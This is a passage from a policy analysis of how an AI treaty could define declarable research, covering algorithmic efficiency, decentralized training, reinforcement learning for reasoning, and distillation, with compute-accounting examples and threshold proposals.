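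Chinchilla and Gopher used about the same compute, so declarations listing only FLOP would have made the two runs look similar and would not have shown that DeepMind had found a better way to divide compute between parameters and training tokens. Declaring the 400 small runs would not have revealed this either, unless DeepMind had described its findings. Including the number of parameters and tokens in the large run's declaration would have shown the change directly.

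A separate category for scaling-law studies therefore looks mostly unnecessary. The form for a large run could include a line for the total compute of the trials used to plan it. Studies that never led to a large run would remain undeclared. This omission matters most when a laboratory uses a series of small runs to compare training methods, as Li and colleagues suggest doing with their formula, because a better method can be important even if the laboratory doesn't use it in a large run that year.

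## Algorithmic efficiency research

Algorithmic efficiency research looks for training methods that reach the same performance with less compute. This is usually the goal when a laboratory compares training methods in small runs. The results weaken compute thresholds, and *The Closing Window* points out that they could eventually let developers train a dangerous model on a small, unmonitored cluster.

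Governments therefore have a strong reason to want this research declared. Unfortunately, it is the hardest of the six categories to define.

Algorithmic efficiency research has at least five parts. The examples below are among the 36 methods from Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 that Barnett analyzed in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025).

| Part | What researchers change | Example | Compute used to develop it (FLOP) | Does it lower the FLOP needed for training? |
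|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | The arrangement of the network | Transformer | 4.0 × 10^19 | Yes |
| Optimizer | The rule that turns errors into changes to the weights | AdamW | 1.8 × 10^19 | Yes |
| Data selection | Which text the model learns from | Removing duplicate lines from web pages | 2.8 × 10^21 | Yes |
| Number formats | How many bits each number takes up | FP8-LM, which trains with 8-bit numbers | 1.1 × 10^23 | No, but chips process shorter numbers faster |
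| Low-level code | How a chip carries out the same calculation | FlashAttention | 6.2 × 10^20 | No, but the chip finishes sooner |

Data selection may matter most, although MIRI's restriction on general methods doesn't mention it. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) used small-scale tests to compare improvements in models since GPT-2 with improvements in training text since 2019. On what they call a naive reading of the results, most of the progress between 2019 and 2024 came from better data. A treaty that left data out could therefore miss much of the progress it was meant to track, but including data would extend the treaty to ordinary archival work, such as a librarian removing duplicate pages from a web archive.

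A drafter also has to decide whether the definition covers efficiency in running a finished model, known as inference, as well as in training it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls one model more efficient than another if it achieves the same performance with less training or inference compute. A treaty concerned with training could leave inference out, although some methods save compute in both.

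### Measuring a gain

The compute-equivalent gain is the compute the old method needs divided by the compute the new method needs for the same performance.

Suppose a student trains a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens, using a standard optimizer. This takes 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. With a new optimizer, the model reaches the same loss after only 14 billion tokens:

6 × (1 × 10^9) × (14 × 10^9) = 8.4 × 10^19 FLOP

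Gain = (1.2 × 10^20) / (8.4 × 10^19) = 1.43

The new optimizer needs 30% less compute, a 1.43-fold gain. But another honest student could have measured a different gain, because the result depends on how well the standard optimizer was tuned. Researchers long believed that SGD, an older optimizer, was much worse than its successor Adam at training transformers. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports that a later study found only a very small gap once SGD had the right settings. If the student had spent another week tuning the standard optimizer, the 1.43-fold gain might have shrunk to 1.1.

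Gains from separate projects don't simply multiply either. Gundlach's team measured several improvements one at a time, and multiplying the results gave a 21.7-fold efficiency gain. When the team combined the improvements in one model, the gain was 7.9-fold. A government that multiplied the gains on its declaration forms would probably overestimate its laboratories' progress.

A treaty also has to say what a new method is compared with. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that developers differ by up to a factor of 61 in the compute they need for a given capability. A laboratory that is behind its competitors might cut its compute by a factor of ten and only match a method that another company keeps secret. That would be a tenfold gain over its own previous method but no gain over the best method in the world. Because the laboratory has no way of knowing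 this, the treaty would have to name a public reference method and replace it when it became outdated.

### How fast methods have improved

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known estimate of the historical rate. The researchers collected the results of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 on two standard collections of test text, and fitted a version of DeepMind's scaling formula in which every parameter and token becomes more effective each year. They estimate that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At the central estimate, a given amount of compute becomes 2.7 times as effective each year.

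Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 implies a total gain of about 22,000-fold. Ho and his co-authors call this extrapolation naive and say that they never observed even a 10,000-fold gain in their data. They also can't separate the effects of better algorithms from those of better training text.

Most later estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which Ho also worked on, has a central estimate of 6 times a year, according to his *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, 2026). MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* follows the model with the least training compute at each level of capability, and gets 60 times a year with one way of averaging the results. Ho's best guess, which includes post-training, is now 10 times a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

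These estimates are very sensitive to the choice of models. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and roughly a fifth of the training compute. Ho notes that this pair, taken literally, implies an annual efficiency gain of 5^12, or about 240 million-fold.

The estimates also measure different things. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that efficiency improves about 3× per year, close to the 2024 estimate, but it bases this on the falling price of running models, after removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware.

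Drafters might want to cover only projects that would save more compute than a typical year of progress. Laboratories could not apply that threshold if a typical year could mean a factor of 2 or a factor of 50. Drafters could instead set a fixed factor, such as 1.5, but laboratories would still have to predict whether a project would reach it.

### Gains that depend on scale

The same method can save far more compute in a large model than in a small one. Gundlach and his colleagues replaced the modern components of a small transformer with older ones, one at a time. Most of the modern components saved less than a factor of two in compute.

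They then compared transformers with LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time, training both at several sizes up to 29 million parameters. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the training budgets of 2023, they estimated that the switch from LSTMs to early transformers cut the compute needed by a factor of 352. The move from Kaplan's scaling recipe to DeepMind's cut it by a further factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the 3,360-fold total gain that the team could reconstruct.

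According to Epoch AI, the largest LSTM run in the study used less than 10^17 FLOP, so reaching the 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP requires extrapolating by a factor of more than 100,000. The exact multipliers are therefore doubtful, but the gap did widen within the range the team tested.

This makes an effect-based definition harder to apply, because a method has no single gain to declare. The student's gain of 1.43 might be 1.0 or 5 in a frontier model. A treaty could require the gain at 10^25 FLOP to be declared, but only a few companies could measure it.

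The choice of reference method also matters more once gains depend on scale. In one example from Gundlach and colleagues, developers train ever larger mixture-of-experts models without changing the method. The models' efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at twice that of ordinary transformers. A laboratory could therefore report rapid progress or none for the same work, depending on the reference method it chose.

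Future gains also may not depend on scale in the same way. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers may have developed methods suited to large models because their compute was growing. Barnett similarly thinks that strict limits on compute could push researchers toward methods that need less of it. A treaty that limited large runs might therefore encourage the research that is hardest to define.

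### How little compute a new method needs

For each of the 36 methods he studied, Barnett added up the compute of every model trained for the original paper and recorded the speed of the hardware, where the information was available. Half of the methods took less than 10^21 FLOP, including nine that took a negligible amount. He found hardware figures for only 23 of the 36 methods. Of those 23, 13 or 14 used hardware no faster than eight H100 chips, depending on how the speed of an H100 is rounded.

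The transformer took 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which one H100 at 40% of its peak speed could do in about 28 hours. Yet Gundlach's team attributes 72% of the gains it measured, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from LSTMs to transformers. A method's importance is evidently a poor guide to the size of the experiments behind it.

Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments and the earlier research on which each method builds. On the other hand, they show what researchers used, and a team with fewer chips might have managed with less.

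Newer methods tend to take more compute. Among methods that took more than a negligible amount, total compute grew by a factor of about 2.5 each year. If the trend continued, median compute would reach 10^24 FLOP by 2028, and a fixed threshold would cover a growing share of new methods. However, compute may have grown partly because researchers happened to have larger clusters.

### A new optimizer and faster attention code

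Suppose the treaty covers research that "seeks to reduce the compute needed to train frontier models". The student with the new optimizer has one chip, no access to a frontier model and no plans to build one. Like most people who design optimizers, she hopes her method will work on models of every size. If that hope is enough to bring her work under the treaty, much of academic machine learning is declarable. If the treaty applies only when she expects a large gain at frontier scale, she has no basis for saying whether to expect one, even after her experiment.

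The history of AdamW suggests that asking researchers about the potential uses of their work could miss advances that later matter for frontier AI. Two academics in Germany published the optimizer in 2017, after experiments that one H100 could repeat in about 12 hours. They tested it mainly on image classifiers. If asked about its potential uses, they could honestly have mentioned better image recognition and left out language models. Meta later used AdamW to train Llama 3, and DeepSeek used it to train DeepSeek-V3.

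An optimizer uses a network's errors to calculate corrections, and the calculation is the same whether the network predicts words, rainfall or tumors. A company that adopts an optimizer from image recognition may only have to change a few settings, whereas the South Korean scientists who moved from separating ytterbium isotopes to separating uranium isotopes had to retune their lasers.

**Faster attention code** raises a different problem. Attention is the part of a transformer that compares each token with others in the text. Ordinary code writes a large table of these comparisons to the chip's main memory and then reads it back, which can take longer than the arithmetic. FlashAttention, published in 2022 by a team at an American university, gets mathematically the same result by working through the table in small blocks inside the chip's fastest memory, without ever storing the whole table.

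Gundlach and his colleagues note that FlashAttention saves time without reducing the number of operations. Its compute-equivalent gain is therefore no more than one, and a definition based on FLOP would exclude it. But if similar code raised a cluster's average speed from 30% to 40% of its peak, a training run of 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP on 10,000 H100 chips would take 18 days instead of 24.

A drafter could cover such code by referring to time or cost instead of FLOP. But the definition would also cover better compilers, faster network cables and, on a literal reading, a cheaper electricity contract. The university team would probably have to declare its code regardless of its purpose, since transformers also translate web pages and analyze proteins.

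A research project's effect is hard to judge even after the model is finished. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares DeepSeek-V3, which took 2.8 million chip-hours to train, with a Llama model that took 30.8 million on better chips and performed no better. Even if DeepSeek's figures are right, which some people doubt, the elevenfold difference comes from several changes to the network and the number formats, among other things. There was no single research project behind it that could have been declared.

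### Declaring validation runs

The best answer to these difficulties is to require declaration of only the large experiments. Epoch AI reports that Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, has said that many methods that work well in small models fail in large ones, so a frontier company can't rely on the student's result. Gundlach's team adds that some methods might make small models worse but improve large ones. Someone therefore has to test a promising idea with a lot of compute before it can improve frontier models.

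A treaty could define a validation run as a pretraining run above a stated number of FLOP that tests whether a change in method still helps at a larger scale. A laboratory knows a run's planned compute and purpose before starting it. Students and university teams whose runs fall below the threshold would have nothing to declare.

A treaty that covered large pretraining runs would already cover every run of that size used to validate a new method. A separate category would add only the information that the laboratory is testing a new method, which a yes-or-no question on the existing form could provide. The question would take little effort to complete, but the answers might not be informative, because few laboratories repeat a large run without changing anything, so most honest declarants would tick "yes".

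A compute threshold would also miss many methods. Of Barnett's 36 methods, 12 took more than 10^22 FLOP to develop, seven more than 10^23 and none more than 10^24. These are totals for whole papers, so a threshold applied to each run would catch even fewer. Barnett adds that only some of the papers include tests at large scale, so a later validation run might have crossed the threshold even if the work in the original paper did not.

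Some methods can be tested without such a run. Thirteen of the 36 are faster ways of doing mathematically equivalent calculations. The trained model comes out the same, so an engineer only has to run a few steps and time them. Testing PTD-P, a way of dividing a model among chips, took a negligible number of operations but used hardware equivalent to about 480 H100s. This test would fall below a threshold based on FLOP but above one based on the number of chips.

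A company can also skip the trial and use a new method in its next main run, if small runs make it confident enough. Other governments would see a declaration for the main run but might not learn that the method had changed.

Finally, validation comes late in a method's development. The transformer was already public when companies began to train very large models with it, so declarations of those runs would have shown who was adopting the idea but not who was working on the next one. Governments that want to know how quickly methods are improving would learn more from declarations that include both compute and test results, which would show whether the same performance took less compute each year.

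### Training across many separate sites

One kind of efficiency research has a more specific aim, which is to let chips in different cities train a model together. In ordinary training, chips exchange corrections to the weights after every step, over very fast connections inside a data center. For a model with 10 billion parameters, one set of 16-bit corrections takes up 20 gigabytes. Sending it over a connection of one gigabit per second takes 160 seconds, while the step itself may take only a few, so chips linked at that speed would be idle nearly all the time.

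Decentralized training methods reduce this exchange. In DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their results. If a step takes 10 seconds and the sites combine results every 500 steps, the 160-second transfer adds about 3% to the training time.

MIRI's draft lists this research separately because it could defeat chip monitoring. Scher and colleagues would ban keeping more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of peak speed would need about five years to perform 10^24 operations. Ten such groups in ten cities could do it in about six months if they trained one model together without losing much time. Barnett also warns that progress in this area could significantly challenge limits on large training runs.

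The version on the *If Anyone Builds It* website covers "distributed or decentralized training methods", which, read literally, would include routine work at every frontier company. Engineers call any training that uses many chips "distributed", even if the chips are all in one building. Nine of Barnett's 36 methods, including PTD-P, are techniques for large-scale distributed training.

A better definition would be research on methods for training one model at two or more sites whose connections are too slow for ordinary training. It should apply even if the researchers simulate the sites inside one data center, which is easy to do by limiting how often groups of chips communicate.

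This definition does well on most of the five tests. It fits on one line of a form. Researchers know from the start that they are trying to train over slow connections, whereas they can't know how much compute a new optimizer will save. Because the definition describes what a method makes possible, much as "enrichment" does, it would cover successors to DiLoCo that work differently.

Three kinds of project would still cause trouble:

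- **A company with two campuses** might train one model on both, using its own fiber-optic cables. Two honest companies could disagree about whether the cables are "too slow". The parties would have to agree on a speed per chip and update it as networks improved.
- **Hospitals** sometimes train a shared model without exchanging patient records, a technique called federated learning. Phone makers do the same with keyboard predictions. The treaty could exempt work whose only aim is to keep private data where it was collected, but a method developed for that purpose may also help someone who wants to spread a large run across many small sites.
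- **An engineer in an ordinary data center** may reduce communication between chips just to speed up training. The same method might also work between cities. The IAEA's question about what research would be good for if it succeeded suggests declaring it, and an engineer who had never considered separate sites might honestly not do so.

These are real gaps, but they concern a limited set of methods for communicating between chips. Almost every engineer at an AI company would like training to take less compute, but far fewer are trying to make it work over slow connections. The category could still come to include a lot of routine work if companies began spreading most of their large training runs over several sites, for example because no single site had enough electricity.

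The value of the category also depends on the rest of the treaty. If the treaty covers every large pretraining run, a company must declare a run whether it takes place in one city or ten. Research on decentralized training matters mainly if governments rely on lists of large data centers, because they could learn from it when those lists were no longer enough.

MIRI's website version also covers methods optimized for consumer hardware. A treaty should leave this category out, because almost any method that saves memory or arithmetic helps people with cheap chips, and a laboratory would again have to guess which of its efficiency improvements counted.

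## Reinforcement learning for reasoning

A treaty that covered only pretraining would miss a major area of research, reinforcement learning for reasoning, in which a model learns from the scores of its own attempts at tasks. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* proposed that developers compare their progress by how well their models predict the next token, but conceded that this measure does not register gains from reasoning. On OpenAI's graph, GPT-5.2 scores about the same as GPT-4, which is almost three years older. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a commentary on the proposal, concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and reasoning models. The comparison is rough because the graph is based on little test data.

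### The training loop

Suppose a pretrained model receives a mathematics problem whose answer is 12.

1. The model writes several attempts. Each contains some reasoning and a final answer, and they differ because the software picks each token partly at random.
2. A checker scores the attempts. Here it can be a short program that compares each final answer with 12. For a programming exercise, it can run the model's code on test cases.
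3. The software compares each score with the average for the group.
4. The software adjusts the weights so that the tokens in above-average attempts become more likely and the tokens in below-average attempts become less likely.

The loop then repeats with new problems. Nobody has to write out a solution for the model to copy.

A common version of step 3 subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score and divides the result by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the scores vary. If 4 of 16 attempts are right and a right answer earns 1 point, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right attempt then gets a value of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem, even though the laboratory has used computing time on the attempts.

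### DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI released a reasoning model, o1, in 2024 but published little about its training. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes DeepSeek's method in detail. DeepSeek started from the pretrained version of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token. It ran the reinforcement learning loop for 10,400 steps without first showing the model any examples of good reasoning. Each step used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, so the full run included about 5.3 million attempts. The resulting model, R1-Zero, solved 77.9% of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition, up from 15.6% at the start of the run.

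R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek therefore built R1 in several stages, alternating reinforcement learning with ordinary training on example answers.

DeepSeek reported using 101,000 chip-hours for R1-Zero, 41,000 for R1 and 5,000 for creating the example answers. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the total is $294,000. This excludes the pretraining of DeepSeek-V3 and the trial runs on a 30-billion-parameter model that gave DeepSeek the confidence to scale up.

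### How the gains grow with compute

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 chip-hours to compare versions of the loop, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters. They measured the share of new problems that the model solved, and fitted an S-shaped curve to it:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the share of problems solved after C units of compute, R₀ is the share at the start, and A is the ceiling the method approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute that produces half the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If R₀ is 30%, A is 61% and B is 2, the model solves about 46% of problems at C_mid, 55% at twice that compute and 59% at four times.

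The curve the team fitted to the first 50,000 chip-hours of its longest run closely predicted the next 50,000. The team's best combination of methods, called ScaleRL, had a higher ceiling than the combinations the team took from DeepSeek and other companies.

Small changes can raise the ceiling. In one comparison, using 32-bit numbers in the model's final layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. But as in pretraining, some methods that did better with little compute did worse with more. Laboratories therefore have to test their ideas in fairly long runs, which are more likely to exceed a compute threshold.

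### The share of frontier training

No reliable public figure shows how much of a leading company's training compute went into reinforcement learning in 2026, but the trend is clearer. In June 2025, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip and AI industries, described laboratories' spending on reinforcement learning as generally small compared with pretraining. By January 2026, two of the firm's analysts, Kourabi and Patel (2026), thought in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that laboratories were concentrating on scaling it up and that this was producing major gains in capability.

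The highest figure comes from Cursor, an American company that makes programming tools. It put 85% of the compute for its model Composer 2.5 into "additional training and RL" on top of an open model. The figure is the company's own and includes training other than reinforcement learning. It is also a poor guide to companies that pretrain their own models. *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026) reports that Scale AI, which prepares training data for DeepMind, Meta and others, now works mostly on reinforcement learning. This does not show how much of its customers' compute goes to reinforcement learning.

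Researchers also disagree about what share of compute should go to reinforcement learning. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained small models to play chess. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) describes a mathematical model in which the best share first rises and then falls, and pretraining gets the most compute throughout.

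In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Toby Ord argues that the rapid growth was possible only because it started from a very low base. Using OpenAI's published results, he estimates that an improvement requiring 100 times more compute when a finished model answers questions would require 10,000 times more through reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* replies that the data are limited and that the training has probably become more efficient since.

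A treaty should therefore give reinforcement learning its own threshold rather than assume it makes up a fixed share of training, because a company that starts from someone else's open model may have little or no pretraining to declare.

### Counting the compute

For a model with N active parameters, generating a token takes about 2N operations and training on it takes about 6N. Laboratories differ in how many of their generated tokens they train on. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on each attempt once. ScaleRL drops any problem on which all attempts got the same score, and stops using a problem once the model has solved it in at least 90% of attempts.

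Suppose two laboratories each use a model with 50 billion active parameters to generate 100 billion tokens. One laboratory trains on all of its tokens, and the other trains on a quarter of its own.

| | Trains on every token | Trains on one in four |
|---|---|---|
| Generation (FLOP) | 1.0 × 10^22 | 1.0 × 10^22 |
| Weight updates (FLOP) | 3.0 × 10^22 | 7.5 × 10^21 |
| Total (FLOP) | 4.0 × 10^22 | 1.75 × 10^22 |
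| Generation as a share of the total | 25% | 57% |

If a treaty set a threshold of 10^22 FLOP and counted only weight updates, the first laboratory would have to declare its run and the second would not. Yet both models made the same number of attempts, and the second may have learned almost as much, since the discarded attempts might not have improved it anyway. If the treaty counted total compute instead, both laboratories would have to declare their runs.

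**Scoring** can make a similar difference. A program that compares two numbers uses almost no compute, but some laboratories use another AI model to judge each step of the reasoning. Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, measured the effect at a university, using a 3-billion-parameter model. In the best-performing runs, weight updates took about 72% of the compute when simple rules did the scoring and about 44% when a 7-billion-parameter model did. With a total of 2 × 10^22 FLOP, the updates would take 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP in the first case and 8.8 × 10^21 in the second, again on opposite sides of the threshold.

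Additional passes through the network are easier to overlook. DeepSeek's method discourages the model from drifting too far from an earlier copy of itself, so the earlier copy must also process every attempt. This raises the total from 8N to about 10N operations per token.

Chip-hours are a poor substitute for counting operations, because reinforcement learning uses much less of a chip's peak speed than pretraining does. Denain and Wu assume that it uses 5% to 20% in their main text and 1% to 10% in their appendix. R1-Zero's 101,000 chip-hours could therefore represent between 3.6 × 10^21 and 7.2 × 10^22 FLOP. The number of hours also depends on the software. The cloud company Snowflake reports in *Arctic RL* that removing redundant calculations, along with other improvements, cut the training time of one model from about five days to 36 hours on the same 32 chips.

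The best-known figure for R1-Zero depends on the unit used to measure compute. Khatri and colleagues put its reinforcement learning at 3.75% of its pretraining compute, which appears to be a ratio of chip-hours. DeepSeek gives only the maximum length of the attempts, but if they averaged 8,000 tokens, the reinforcement learning took about 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP, or roughly 0.5% of the operations used in pretraining.

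The best rule is to count 2N for every token that a model in the loop generates or reads, using that model's own N, and 6N every time the developer trains on a token. The count would include discarded attempts but exclude repeated calculations (as the European rules do) and test cases that run on ordinary processors. The rule slightly overstates the compute for teams like Wilhelm and Kao's, which trained small add-ons to a frozen model and used closer to 4N per token, but having one formula for everyone is worth that error.

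### A narrow definition

A treaty could require states to declare:

*Training that changes the weights of a general-purpose language model using scores that software assigns to the model's own attempts at tasks, if the planned run could take more than 10^22 FLOP for generation, scoring and weight updates together.*

An official could list reinforcement learning for reasoning on a form in one line. Developers already treat it as an activity they can name and stop. In August 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on models intended for deployment for two weeks while it strengthened its safeguards, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. The pause is only modest evidence that a treaty could define the activity, because OpenAI didn't have to agree with anyone else on what the pause covered.

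Honest laboratories would probably disagree more about the method than about the scoring. To create example answers for R1, DeepSeek had an earlier version of the model attempt each question several times, kept only the correct attempts, and used them for ordinary supervised training. Some engineers would call this reinforcement learning and others would not. The definition avoids the term and covers DeepSeek's procedure because the scores determined which attempts changed the weights. If one model writes the attempts and a different one learns from them, the work is closer to distillation.

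"General-purpose" should refer to the model at the start of a training run. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes Cursor's earlier model as specialized for software engineering, but Cursor made it by training Kimi K2.5, a general-purpose Chinese model. If the term referred to the finished model, Cursor could reasonably leave that run out of a declaration. Using the starting model also means that nobody has to predict what the model will become.

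A laboratory can't know the exact compute in advance, because models tend to write longer answers as training goes on. But it can calculate a maximum from the number of attempts it plans and the length allowed for each. DeepSeek capped R1-Zero's attempts at 32,768 tokens and later at 65,536. If every attempt had reached the cap, the run would have taken 7.8 × 10^22 FLOP, about five times the estimate above. The definition therefore uses the most compute a run could take. Laboratories will have to declare some runs that end up below the threshold, which is acceptable for a declaration.

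The threshold of 10^22 FLOP is a judgment. MIRI's limit for post-training, 10^23 FLOP, would have missed R1-Zero even at its maximum length. A threshold of 10^22 would leave out some of the ScaleRL experiments. If their chips, each rated at about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second, ran at 5% to 20% of peak speed, the longest run took between 4.5 × 10^22 and 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP and would be declarable. The tests of 16,000 chip-hours could fall on either side of the threshold, and the initial comparisons of about 4,000 chip-hours would fall below it. A company could therefore find a better method in undeclared runs, though it would probably have to declare the run that confirmed it.

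### Robots, refusals and university mathematics

Engineers have long used reinforcement learning to teach robots to walk or grasp objects, usually with a small network trained from scratch. This work does not use a language model, so the definition excludes it regardless of how much compute it takes.

But Wilhelm and Kao note that robot systems increasingly use large pretrained models to plan, interpret instructions and choose movements. Suppose a warehouse company trains a language model to plan routes for its robots, and a simulator checks whether each box reaches the right shelf. The company would have to declare a run above the threshold. This is probably correct, since practice at planning may also help the model with other tasks. A model that began as a language model but now produces only movements is a harder case. The rule about the model at the start of the run would cover its first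 conversion but not later training.

The same run can train a model both to reason and to refuse harmful requests, although these sound like different activities and a government might want to exempt the second. In R1's second stage of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek used fixed rules to score mathematics and code, and other AI models to score how helpful and safe the answers were. It had trained the safety scorer on 106,000 examples labeled "safe" or "unsafe". DeepSeek used the helpfulness and safety scores only in the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps.

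A drafter could exclude refusal training by limiting the definition to tasks with a checkable right answer, but that would also exclude training in which an AI model scores proofs or research plans. Such training may matter more as laboratories run out of problems with simple answers. An exemption based on the developer's purpose would be worse, because a company could describe a run that trained refusals along with other tasks as safety training. A simpler definition would cover any score that software assigns, and the declaration form would ask what kinds of task the run included. A company that trained only refusals would rarely reach 10^22 FLOP, and one that did would only have to complete the form.

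Universities are further from the threshold. Wilhelm and Kao's largest model had 7 billion parameters and made two attempts of up to 2,048 tokens at each problem in a public mathematics collection of about 53,000. With simple scoring rules, one pass through the collection would take at most 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP, so they could make more than 800 passes without reaching the threshold. Even pretraining a 4-billion-parameter model on 320 billion tokens, which *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) prices at about $26,000, takes only 7.7 × 10^21 FLOP. Khatri and colleagues complain that the need for large experiments sidelines most academics in this field, but it also lets a treaty threshold exempt most universities without exempting much frontier work.

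### Building task environments

A task environment is a setting where a model can attempt a task, plus a checker that scores the result. For example, an engineer might take a working program, remove one feature and ask the model to restore it. A thousand copies of the model can try at once, each with its own copy of the program, and automatic tests show which ones succeeded.

Environments may be as important as compute. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, a 2026 essay, describes the laboratories' main bet as training on millions of checkable tasks across thousands of environments. It attributes models' slow progress at using ordinary websites partly to a shortage of such environments. A thousand copies of a model can't practice buying things on Amazon, because Amazon would block them, so someone has to build imitation websites, which takes a lot of labor. Cursor has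 started to automate part of its environment-building, using earlier versions of its model to set up environments and check that they run.

A company that builds and sells environments does not change any model's weights, so it would have nothing to declare under the definition. The state where a customer trains on them would declare the run. This leaves a gap, because a large stock of new environments could be an early sign of what a laboratory plans to teach its models.

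A separate category for environments would close the gap but cover far too much. Most professional software comes with automatic tests, and a model could practice on nearly all of it. A website that grades students' programming exercises is also an environment, and so is an examination that researchers use only to measure a finished model. These differ from training environments mainly in how people later use them, which the builder may not know. The declaration for each large run could instead include a line giving the kinds of environment used and whether an outside company supplied them, which would provide much of the same information.

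### Whether the name will last

Specific methods change too quickly for a treaty to list. Khatri and colleagues compare GRPO, which DeepSeek used, with DAPO, GSPO and CISPO, three alternatives that other teams published within a few months of one another in 2025. The four methods differ mostly in how strongly each of the model's attempts at a problem may change its weights. A treaty that named GRPO in January 2025 would have been out of date by the summer, but all four fit the definition above.

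The boundary between training stages is also becoming less distinct. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to models that had not finished pretraining. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) compares the usual sequence of stages with a unified method that follows a shared period of pretraining. The unified method produced more accurate models at the smallest and largest budgets tested, but the usual sequence was sometimes better in between. OpenAI acknowledges that progress in algorithms can blur the distinction between training stages.

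A definition tied to "post-training" would fail if these methods spread. The proposed wording would still apply because it doesn't mention a training stage, but a laboratory that mixed both kinds of training in one run would need to divide the compute. It could count the compute for tokens that the model generated and was scored on toward the 10^22 threshold, and the compute for all other training tokens toward the pretraining threshold.

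Learning from everyday use would be harder to include in the definition. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* expects models to improve from the work they do for customers. If a lawyer corrects a model's draft contract and the developer uses the correction to adjust the weights, the feedback comes from a person rather than from automatic scoring. To include this kind of training, the parties would have to drop the requirement for automatic scoring, and the definition would then cover almost any training on feedback. The training might also continue indefinitely, with no single run to measure, but a treaty could add up the compute for each model over a year.

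## Distillation

Reinforcement learning involves a lot of trial and error. A laboratory can avoid much of it through distillation, which means training its model (the student) on the answers of another model (the teacher) that has already undergone reinforcement learning.

Distillation is easier to define than most of the other candidates because the definition only has to specify that one model is trained on the outputs of another. A laboratory knows before training starts whether it plans to do this. But banks, factories and students also distill models, and in 2026 the United States and China began to argue over when distillation amounts to theft.

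### Four uses of the word

**Matching a teacher's probabilities.** The name comes from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, who wanted to compress a large network, or a group of networks, into a small one. Suppose a network sorts pictures into dogs, cats and cars. It gives each label a score and turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T)

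Here z_i is the score for label i, and T is a setting called the temperature, normally 1. If a picture of a dog gets scores of 9, 5 and 1, the probabilities are 98.2% for dog, 1.8% for cat and 0.03% for car. At a temperature of 4, they become 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. A student trained on these softer probabilities learns that the picture looks more like a cat than a car, which it could not learn from the label "dog" alone.

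The student's training minimizes a weighted average of two errors:

Loss = α × T² × H(teacher, student) + (1 − α) × H(true label, student)

H is cross-entropy, a measure of how badly the student's probabilities fit the target. In the first term, both models use the higher temperature. The factor T² compensates for this temperature, which shrinks the corrections from that term by a factor of about T². The weight α is usually close to 1, so the student learns mostly from the teacher.

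A developer can distill a model by training a student model on text that a teacher model wrote. The teacher answers a large number of questions, and the student learns to predict the answers token by token, as it would with any other text. The developer doesn't need the teacher's probabilities or weights.

According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), frontier laboratories routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper versions for customers.

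A developer can copy a rival's model by sending questions to its public service and training on the replies. These services usually return only text, or at most the probabilities of a few likely tokens, so the student model generally learns from text.

Matching probabilities and training on text are methods of distillation, whereas compression and copying differ in who owns the teacher model and whether the owner agreed. A treaty could define distillation by the method, by the owner's consent, or by neither. In 2015, the year the term was coined, the thesis *Distilling Model Knowledge* already used it for any transfer of knowledge from "a cumbersome model to a convenient model".

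### The R1 students and s1

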